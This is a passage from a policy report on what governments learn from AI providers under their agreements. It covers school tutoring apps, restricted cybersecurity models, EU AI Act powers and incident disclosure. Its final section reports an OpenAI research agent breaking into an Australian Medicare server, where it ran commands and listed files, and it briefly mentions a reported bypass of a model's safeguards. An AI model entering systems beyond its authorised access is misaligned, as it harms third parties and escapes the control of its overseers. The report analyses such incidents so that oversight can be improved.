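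Some of the pupils who aren't using the school app are probably using ordinary ChatGPT, which several pupils called better in the foundation's survey of 182. No contract between the foundation and OpenAI for the school app would give Estonia records of what ordinary ChatGPT tells pupils.

#### Evaluation with the provider as partner

Estonian universities have had more influence over the product than most customers could expect. Researchers at Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app ask pupils questions instead of simply giving them answers. The foundation has its own development team, which adjusts the app's instructions in response to users' comments. Visak told GovInsider that he was pushing the companies to localise their safety rules for under-18s, so that a pupil in distress is told to call 112, Estonia's emergency number, instead of the American 911. That he was pushing for this suggests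 that the contract had not settled it.

The universities' part in evaluation is less independent. OpenAI worked with Tartu and Stanford to develop the framework for measuring learning outcomes, and it is also a partner in the study of Estonian pupils. The company has a commercial interest in the result, although the academic partners make a bad result harder to hide. The study also measures whether pupils learn more, not whether the tutor gives dangerous advice. The foundation expects to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the full findings a year later.

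In November 2026 OpenAI published a report on its work with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), OpenAI advises governments to go further and arrange independent evaluations that the supplier cannot refuse, and accepts that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. Any ministry could cite this advice in negotiations, because OpenAI would find it awkward to reject a clause it recommends. No public statement shows that Estonia has such a clause.

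The foundation commissioned an independent review of the programme. Between January and June 2026, a group at Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the app and related documents and interviewed the people in charge. Its leaders included Sutrop, who had asked about the contract in parliament. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists twelve risks, among them that schools "may have limited means and control" to meet their legal obligations, that an app under a foreign provider's control may convey values that conflict with Estonia's, and that the provider may raise its prices. The group also assessed how each party, including the technology companies, could reduce the risks, according to the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht (*Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses*, 2026). The companies have no duty to follow the advice unless a contract requires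 it.

The Estonian Language Institute has begun comparing models on Estonian language, culture and safety. This evaluation depends less on OpenAI's cooperation than any of Estonia's others.

### Rwanda

Anthropic's three-year memorandum with Rwanda covers more sensitive work than Estonia's school app, but less is public about its terms. Anthropic said it would support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts against malaria and maternal deaths. The memorandum also includes an earlier education agreement that provided 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators and an AI learning companion for eight African countries. Anthropic did not mention any of the four kinds of access in its announcement.

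Both sides presented the deal as a way to make Rwanda more capable. Paula Ingabire, the minister for information technology, said the goal was to design and deploy AI nationally "with an emphasis on our context". Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's programme for socially beneficial uses, said the training would let teachers, health workers and public servants use AI "safely and independently".

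Sofi objects that no parliamentary body, international organisation or civil-society group reviewed the memorandum before signature, because no rule anywhere requires this for a commercial AI partnership. He contrasts this with clinical trials, where review boards protect people who are not party to the agreement between a drug company and a ministry. He doesn't accuse either side of misconduct, and he calls Rwanda's decision "a calculated bet" on attracting technology companies early.

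Sofi's criticism and Anthropic's account can both be true. Well-trained health workers may notice that a model has begun to give worse answers, but their training does not oblige Anthropic to warn them before it changes the model. An outside review would not have created that duty either, although reviewers could have asked for it while Rwanda could still refuse to sign. Sofi also writes that the memorandum has no provision for what happens to Rwanda's health priorities if Anthropic's commercial strategy changes. Outsiders cannot check this claim without the memorandum's text.

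Rwanda probably needs notice of model changes more than anything else. Claude Opus 4.5 was available when Rwanda signed its three-year agreement in February 2026, and Anthropic will switch the model off on its own API on 22 January 2027, less than a year later. If the health ministry has built anything on that model, it has the same 60 days as every other customer to test a replacement, unless a private clause gives it longer.

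Rwanda may have better access to logs. Government developers who build on the API can store every question and answer, regardless of the memorandum's terms. But the ministry probably has no central record of what teachers ask, because their Claude Pro licences are individual subscriptions.

### Singapore, Malta and Greece

Singapore's memorandum with OpenAI comes with a commitment by the company to invest more than S$300 million, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The main part is an applied AI laboratory, OpenAI's first outside the United States, which is to grow to more than 200 engineering and technical roles in the next few years. Its staff will help organisations in Singapore use models in areas including public services, finance and healthcare. The ministry's summary also covers training for teachers and software engineers, and AI applications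 that citizens can use when dealing with the state. It does not mention logs, evaluations, incident reports or model changes.

The laboratory might still give Singapore information that a contract would not. An engineer who works beside hospital staff will hear about a fault early and can ask colleagues in San Francisco what caused it. But the engineer works for OpenAI, which decides what to pass on. Singapore's officials may also hesitate to publicly press OpenAI over a fault because the country could lose the investment.

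Malta's agreement with OpenAI is unknown in every column, because the economy minister has refused to publish it.

Greece is in the first group of OpenAI's Education for Countries programme. Digital Watch's *Education for Countries programme signals OpenAI push into public education policy* lists Estonia, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates as the other members. OpenAI offers participants joint research on how AI supports learning and affects teachers' productivity, and says the findings can inform both local policy and "future technology design". A ministry that joins can therefore expect some evidence about its own schools, and the same research helps OpenAI improve its products. The public description of the programme includes no right for governments to test a model for safety or to choose the research questions alone.

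### Australia and Britain

Australia and Britain have published the full text of their memoranda, so readers can be certain what the documents leave out. Both countries have a national AI safety body, and both memoranda cover technical cooperation in some form.

Clause 2.1 of the Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic lists "Technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions", then refers to Australia's AI Safety Institute and the aim of a shared understanding of capabilities and risks. The clause has no main verb and doesn't specify who will send what to whom, or when, so Anthropic could comply by holding one meeting a year. The memorandum is firmer on data centres, where Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations.

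Anthropic's announcement promises more than the signed memorandum. Anthropic (2026) says that it "will share our findings on emerging model capabilities and risks" and will take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum mentions neither findings nor evaluations. The announcement also compares the arrangement to those with the American, British and Japanese safety institutes, which it credits with "early access and technical information sharing". Early access would let Australian staff test a model before its release, but the memorandum does not provide for it. Anthropic also says it will share economic data with the government, while the memorandum says only that the parties will be "drawing on" such data.

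The reason for the difference is not public. Lawyers may have trimmed the memorandum, or Anthropic may have described plans that the two sides had discussed but not written down. The announcement is more useful to the Australian institute because its staff can quote a specific public promise when they ask for test results, although they cannot enforce either document.

Britain's memorandum with OpenAI is a little clearer about its purpose. According to the text published by DSIT, the two sides will work together to learn what models can do and what security risks they pose, and to reduce those risks. The measures are all optional and include joint safety research, work on safeguards and an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. Britain already worked with OpenAI's safety staff, so it had less need for a memorandum that set out that relationship.

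Neither text mentions logs, incident reports or changes to models. Smaller states will probably find it hard to get terms on these in a published memorandum. They might do better in a private contract, where a provider can make a concession without every other customer asking for the same.

### Whether non-binding agreements are worth signing

The argument against memoranda is that they constrain the government more than the provider. Sofi points out that Rwanda's memorandum is non-binding but still creates dependence. Once nurses have learned to work with a model and developers have written software around it, leaving is expensive for the government, while the provider can reduce its support with few legal consequences. A signing ceremony also gives a minister something to announce, which may weaken the pressure to negotiate a contract with binding duties.

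Defenders can reply that memoranda establish working contacts, and that engineers who know each other share information that lawyers would not put in a contract. Anthropic makes a similar argument, saying its arrangements with safety institutes have helped governments form "an independent view" of where AI is heading. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Brundage and colleagues provide outside support, reporting that government testers with no statutory right of access found safety problems that developers then fixed.

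The published documents suggest, however, that these channels often exist before a memorandum is signed. Britain's memorandum refers to an existing partnership with OpenAI. Anthropic was already working with Rwanda on education, and its announcement describes the memorandum as a way to "formalize and expand" the partnership. Singapore's ministry says OpenAI will "continue collaborating" with two public bodies on training technology workers. A memorandum may protect such a relationship when staff leave or ministers change, but signing one may not be enough to create the relationship.

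A channel also needs someone in government who can assess what the provider shares. Australia can send staff from its AI Safety Institute to a technical exchange, but a ministry with two officials working on AI might be unable to judge the same briefing. Estonia has partly solved this problem by bringing in university researchers, which probably helps explain why it has had a visible effect on the product.

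Even a good channel meets only some of a government's needs. Safety staff at a provider may talk freely about what a new model can do, but they are unlikely to hand over the record of one pupil's conversation. A memorandum also covers only the company that signed it, so Australia's agreement with Anthropic was no help when an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal.

Non-binding terms clearly benefit the government by leaving it free as well. Australia's memorandum gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and Britain's leaves future purchasing decisions open. Either country can still buy from a rival or pass a law the provider dislikes. A small state that accepts free licences has less bargaining power, so it has good reason to insist on the same wording.

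The vagueness of these texts is a bigger weakness than their lack of legal force. If Anthropic had promised to tell Australia's institute about serious incidents within ten days and then took three months, a parliamentary committee could show that it had broken its word, which nobody could do with a promise of "technical exchanges". A provider would give up little by making a specific promise with no legal force, and such a promise might work reasonably well for a company that cares about its reputation with governments. None of the published texts contains a specific promise about incidents or model changes.

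### What the private contracts may contain

The score "absent" for Australia and Britain applies only to their memoranda. Britain's memorandum is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and Australia's allows for "separate arrangements" on particular subjects. Either government may have a confidential contract with a provider that includes everything missing from its memorandum.

Estonia very likely has at least one audit right that its officials have not mentioned, which covers data handling. The GDPR requires each contract in the chain to allow such audits. If the contracts follow the law, the schools can audit the foundation and the foundation can audit OpenAI.

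The terms officials disclose are a biased sample of those they signed. Estonia has publicised the ban on training and the location of the data centres, which parents ask about first. Civil-society groups ask about them too, and Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticises governments for buying AI models without transparency about how they store and process data. The public asks less about model changes, so a ministry might have obtained a clause on them and seen no reason to announce it.

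But officials also have a motive to mention a strong clause when challenged. Sutrop told the Riigikogu committee that she was worried about pupils' privacy and wanted to know how the contracts protected it. Niidas answered in general terms that a contract has to name compliant service providers and set out their legal obligations, and did not mention a right to inspect OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that no special right exists, because he worked for a different ministry and may never have read the contract.

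A minister can say whether the state has a right to logs, evaluations, incident reports and notice of model changes, and how many days' notice it gets, without publishing the contract or revealing the price. Malta's opposition asked for the whole agreement, which the minister could refuse because it contained commercially sensitive information.

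## Who was allowed to test restricted models in 2026

Published agreements rarely show which requests a provider refused. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models is better documented, because several governments said publicly in 2026 whether they could test them. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit software security flaws better than most humans, and it decided which organisations could use the model. The dispute shows which governments get evaluation access when they badly want a provider's model.

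### The first testers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave about 50 organisations access to it under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Until June, only the American and British governments had access, according to Information Age.

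The news outlet POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The other seven agencies may never have asked, so this does not prove that Anthropic refused them.

Small states had to rely on what others published. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed Anthropic's technical material in April and noted that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing". It called the restricted release responsible but encouraged developers to widen access to trusted government partners. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to the model and knew of no local bank that did. The ministry was using published evaluations, threat intelligence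 and its contacts with AI companies to assess the risk, and was working with partners that had access.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, ran its own tests and published the results. It found that Mythos was a significant advance on earlier models but could not say with certainty whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Governments need independent testers to report this kind of uncertainty, because a provider's announcement may not dwell on it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on its findings.

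Governments outside the programme were worried about both Mythos and what it had found. The Next Web reported that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, and that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access.

### The June offer and the American export order

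At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. The next day, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), every organisation chosen had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few institutions in a small state could come close to that figure. Even an attack on a health records system used by every resident of Estonia would affect fewer than 1.5 million people.

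Some governments received access anyway. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre received it for cyber defence, according to B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore*. Canada received access through its national cyber security centre, as BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported, and Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed its inclusion.

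Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos but had not yet granted it. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who said the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access". According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

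On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards of its new Mythos 5 model, to the general public. Three days later, the American government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

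The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It complied, but objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

Anthropic's older models kept working, and so did Mythos Preview for some of its first users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos both confirmed they still had it. Constantin describes ENISA as cut off, but ENISA was still negotiating its terms, so it probably lost access it had been promised rather than access it already had.

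It is unclear whether New Zealand kept the model it had received ten days earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*, asked the country's signals intelligence bureau for any document from before 12 June that identified the risk of losing access. The bureau extended its decision deadline to 21 August because it needed to consult others first.

The order also affected ordinary customers. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. A health ministry halfway through testing Fable would have lost its evaluation access along with the service, since both depend on the same account.

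The United States lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 remained open only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

### Access for ENISA, with limits

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) pointed out that selected partners had been using the model for three months by then. ENISA may use it only for defence. The agency did not get Mythos 5.1, then the latest version. An insider told Techzine that the British institute did not get 5.1 either.

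Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said exactly which configuration ENISA received, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The same model can behave very differently with different safeguards, so if ENISA found that Mythos refused to write an attack, the finding might not hold for the version an American company was using.

OpenAI was quicker to offer access. In May, while Anthropic and the Commission were still talking, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to offer the Commission a new model with similar abilities. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that OpenAI had also begun to contact member states. ENISA first received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and later GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos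 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

The Next Web contrasts the week or so that ENISA waited for Astra with the five months between Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos and ENISA's access. This comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because ENISA got Astra after its release on 3 September, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos 5 generally available. OpenAI's offer in May is better evidence that it was more forthcoming, because the offer concerned a model that the Commission could not simply buy.

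| Body | April and May | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview | Had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Reportedly without Mythos 5.1 |
| ENISA | No confirmed access | Offer, then the American order | Testing Mythos 5, without 5.1 |
| Germany's BSI | Talks but no testing | Germany on the reported list of countries; BSI's own access unclear | Unclear |
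| New Zealand's NCSC | No access | Access before the order | Unclear |
| Ireland's NCSC | No access | Ireland not on the reported list | Unclear |
| Singapore's government | No access | Singapore not on the reported list | Unclear |

Less is publicly documented after September. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for regular access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. In October, Singapore and other countries asked the main AI companies for "full and immediate transparency" (Chee, 2026, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*), but such a request does not oblige them to answer.

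### Why some governments got access

The Decoder attributes this to technical skill. Britain's institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had tested at least 16 models by April, three of them before public launch. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff but struggled to hire specialists, partly because its pay scales are rigid and recruitment takes months.

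The British institute was among the first testers, probably because of its skill. A capable institute is useful to a provider because it may find faults before customers do. The institute, the American government and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and few small ministries could offer that kind of testing.

But skill was not enough to keep access. The British institute was at least as capable in September as in April, yet it reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1. To receive Mythos in June, New Zealand's centre needed people who could use the model to defend networks rather than a famous team of model testers. Network defence is a more common skill than model testing.

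Security is a better explanation for ENISA's delay. Anyone who stole an account could use Mythos to attack the systems it was meant to protect, so Anthropic had good reason to check how ENISA would store credentials and control its users. But security can also be an excuse for delay, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the summer was spent on real security work. Nor does security explain Britain's position, unless Anthropic had begun to doubt an institute it had trusted with earlier models.

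Political ties to the United States seem to have mattered a great deal in June. The Financial Times named fourteen countries whose organisations had joined the programme, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* describes them as close to the United States. Only two of the fourteen, New Zealand and Switzerland, have fewer than ten million people.

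New Zealand and Ireland each have a little over five million people and a national cyber security centre, and neither centre had Mythos in April. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Its centre received the model in June, and by then all five members had access. Ireland is outside the alliance and does not appear on the list. This doesn't prove that membership explains the difference, because the list is incomplete and Anthropic may have expected ENISA to serve Ireland along with the rest of the EU. Switzerland is also on the list, so a formal alliance was not required.

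Commercial rivalry may have helped the EU get an offer from Anthropic, which came about three weeks after OpenAI's offer became public on 11 May. But Anthropic was also under other pressure. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups had written to the Commission in May to call for access, and Anthropic had declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Any of these could have prompted the offer, and Anthropic was planning a wider expansion anyway.

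From June onwards, American government control best explains who could test restricted models. The export order stopped access for governments that Anthropic had already approved, and after 30 June Mythos 5 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it is expanding Project Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", but doesn't say whether those partners can veto an applicant.

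The American government has also arranged to see new models first. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then asked developers to share their most powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before any wider release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that under this order the government sees a model before any other "trusted partner" and that the threshold for inclusion is classified. A foreign government may therefore not know that there is a model to ask for.

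Even the American arrangements are voluntary access in the sense used here. The Next Web points out that CAISI's agreements have no statutory basis and don't let it block a release. But Washington could shut off Fable by sending a letter, so providers have a strong reason to cooperate. A small state that copied CAISI's agreement word for word would get a much weaker agreement because it lacks that power.

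Nobody has explained publicly why Britain and the EU both lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The US government may have restricted access, or Anthropic may have chosen to keep the new version within a smaller group for a while. Either way, the British institute's good relations and record of useful testing did not entitle it to the next version.

Singapore's digital ministry told parliament on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier models. The ministry said the government would therefore maintain access to models from several providers, and that most users did not need the most advanced ones (MDDI, 2026). This approach is sensible for a ministry that wants a tutoring chatbot, but it is less help to a cybersecurity agency, which has to prepare for the most capable model an attacker might obtain.

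### Using a model for defence and auditing its provider

Much of the access in this dispute was permission to use a product. A cybersecurity agency that uses Mythos to test the software that runs a power grid learns about flaws in that software. It may also form an impression of the model, but it is not checking any claim by Anthropic.

The British institute came closer to an audit by measuring what Mythos could do and publishing an assessment that readers could compare with Anthropic's own. But testing capabilities does not show whether the company detects misuse or reports failures promptly. An auditor could check that only in the company's internal records.

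Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but never interact with the model directly. Anthropic reasons that users who can't prompt the model can't steer it towards harm. The restriction also means that a small government can protect its software with Mythos but can't test how the model responds to an attacker's request.

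Stronger models have also brought more scrutiny of customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to defeat the safeguards. A ministry might want these records after an incident, as it might want OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, but Anthropic's statement on the export order mentions no right for customers to see them.

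ENISA's access would not help the education ministry with the dieting complaint, because it would not show what the tutor tells a sixteen-year-old about food. ENISA was testing a different company's model for a different danger, under terms that allow only defensive use.

### What EU law adds

ENISA's arrangement did not depend on the EU's legal power over providers. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to the Commission and to those who build on their models.

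Article 53 requires a provider to give builders documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical means of integrating it and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include logs or safety test results. Builders should eventually learn from the updated documents that a model has changed, but the duty to update does not require the provider to warn anyone beforehand.

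The article covers those who integrate a model into a system of their own, so an Estonian ministry that built its own tutor on an API would normally qualify for this documentation, but a school that only used ChatGPT would not. The foundation behind AI Leap is harder to classify because it adjusts the instructions of an app that OpenAI supplies.

Builders get a little more from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to answer a builder's request for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. A small ministry should use this, since it only has to write a letter. It could ask, for example, what the provider knows about the model's performance in Estonian. The provider could reply that the information is confidential or that the ministry doesn't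 need it.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has much broader powers. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, meaning EU-wide dangers from the most capable models. For these evaluations, it may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses access faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

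Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their own models and reduce the dangers they find. The Next Web mistakenly attributes the power to examine models to this article.

The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The EU kept that date even as it loosened other parts of the Act. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. OpenAI will have switched off one of these models, GPT-4o, on its API by then.

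In April it was uncertain whether the Act covered Mythos. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines are somewhat broader and can cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides in the EU. Fable 5's general release strengthened the Commission's position, because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions.

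Regnier said in May that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the AI Office's powers began in August. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after those powers began. The threat may have helped to conclude the talks, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers existed. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration" for the result, not Article 92, so the episode is little guide to how a compulsory evaluation would work. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web, and would have to choose its cases carefully.

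A small member state cannot use these powers itself, because Article 88 reserves them for the Commission. Its national AI regulator may ask the Commission to act when necessary for the regulator's own work, and Article 89 allows anyone who builds on a model to complain about a breach of the Act. Either route can bring an Estonian complaint about OpenAI to the Commission, which can fine the company based on its worldwide revenue.

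The complaint would still need a legal basis. Bad dieting advice in Estonian is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so the ministry would do better to argue that OpenAI's documentation failed to describe a known limitation. If the Commission took up the case, confidentiality rules in Article 78 might keep the ministry from seeing much of the evidence.

A government outside the EU has neither route. Rwanda can ask Anthropic for the documentation that European builders receive, and Anthropic would lose little by sending it, since it is already written. But the Act does not require Anthropic to help a ministry that builds and uses its own system in Kigali. Non-members may benefit when the Commission forces a provider to repair a model that it sells everywhere, but they have no say in which faults the Commission pursues.

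EU membership would not have protected any country from the order of 12 June. If the US government forbids foreign access to a model while the Commission demands it under Article 92, the provider has to break either US or EU law. The Commission could fine Anthropic for obeying the US order, but ENISA would still be unable to run its tests.

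## When governments were told about incidents

A government that needs an incident report usually doesn't know that there has been an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the government in September. An Australian minister has since tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, so outsiders can follow the warning from the company to the prime minister's office almost day by day.

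### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance system, Medicare, has a website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from the tabled documents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

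The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor.

OpenAI discovered the break-in only after the attack on Hugging Face had come to light, during a review of billions of past agent runs.

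| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the report reaches the national cyber security centre | 88 |
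| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI's part of the delay was 83 days. For up to 54 of those days, it did not know about the breach, so a duty to report would not have helped. Only better monitoring would have shortened that period.

For the other 29 days or more, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" first. This is a reasonable concern, since a hasty message wrongly suggesting that patients' records had been stolen would have caused alarm. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia's staff confirmed it in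 September, so for about four weeks OpenAI knew how to break into a government server and the server's owner did not. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel, sending its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public send security tips. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon told the inquiry staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. An outside researcher who finds a flaw would normally use such an inbox, but OpenAI was reporting its own intrusion, and a foreign company's entry into a government system concerns more people than the team that repairs the server.

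OpenAI had at least one chance to raise the matter in person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

### The government's own delay

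After OpenAI's email arrived, another nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident. The email came at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Services Australia, which checked the inbox once a day, found the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break in.

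Some of this time was well spent, because a public inbox attracts false alarms and the agency had to check that the flaw was real. Services Australia's delay in asking OpenAI for details is harder to explain. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency didn't ask until 22 September, although the original email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were good for malicious attacks but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

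Faster notice from OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had written within three days of 12 August and the government had then moved no faster than it did, the AI Safety Institute would have learned of the breach around 24 August. A smaller state may have fewer layers between its technical staff and its ministers, but it is less likely to have anyone reading a security inbox at the weekend.

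### Why a customer's contract would not have helped

Australia was a third party to this incident. OpenAI's agent entered a system that OpenAI did not supply, during a research task that no Australian body had ordered. A standard breach clause protects only a customer's own data, so it would not have applied even if every Australian department had bought ChatGPT.

A government that buys from a provider could still ask for a wider clause. For example, it could require the provider to tell the national cyber security centre within 72 hours of first suspecting that any of its models, released or not, had entered a public body's system without permission. Such a clause would have required OpenAI to write by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

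The words "first suspecting" matter most, because if the deadline ran from the end of an investigation, OpenAI could have complied with the clause and still written in September. The first notice could be brief, and the provider could send updates as it learned more. The clause should also require the provider to preserve the agent's logs and share them with the affected body, because the server's own records may not show everything the agent tried.

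It also has to name a contact, which the government must arrange. The contact should be an office staffed day and night, with a second recipient who understands AI. Even without a contract, a small state could send these details to the main providers now. The providers would have no duty to use them, but they could no longer say they didn't know whom to contact.

Such a clause would bind only the provider that signed it, and only while the contract ran. A state that bought from OpenAI would have no promise from Anthropic, whose agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. A government needs a law to cover every provider, including those it buys nothing from.

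The trigger in that law would need to be drafted as carefully as the one in a contract. A separate Australian proposal, reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, would let the agency force third parties to quickly disclose any breach involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. The agent appears to have taken no such identifiers in the June incident, so even this power would probably not have applied.

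### What Australia did next

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese announced an urgent review on 24 September and said the government would seek advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The government also set up a taskforce and told departments to check the security of their outdated systems.

OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up its own Australian taskforce. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

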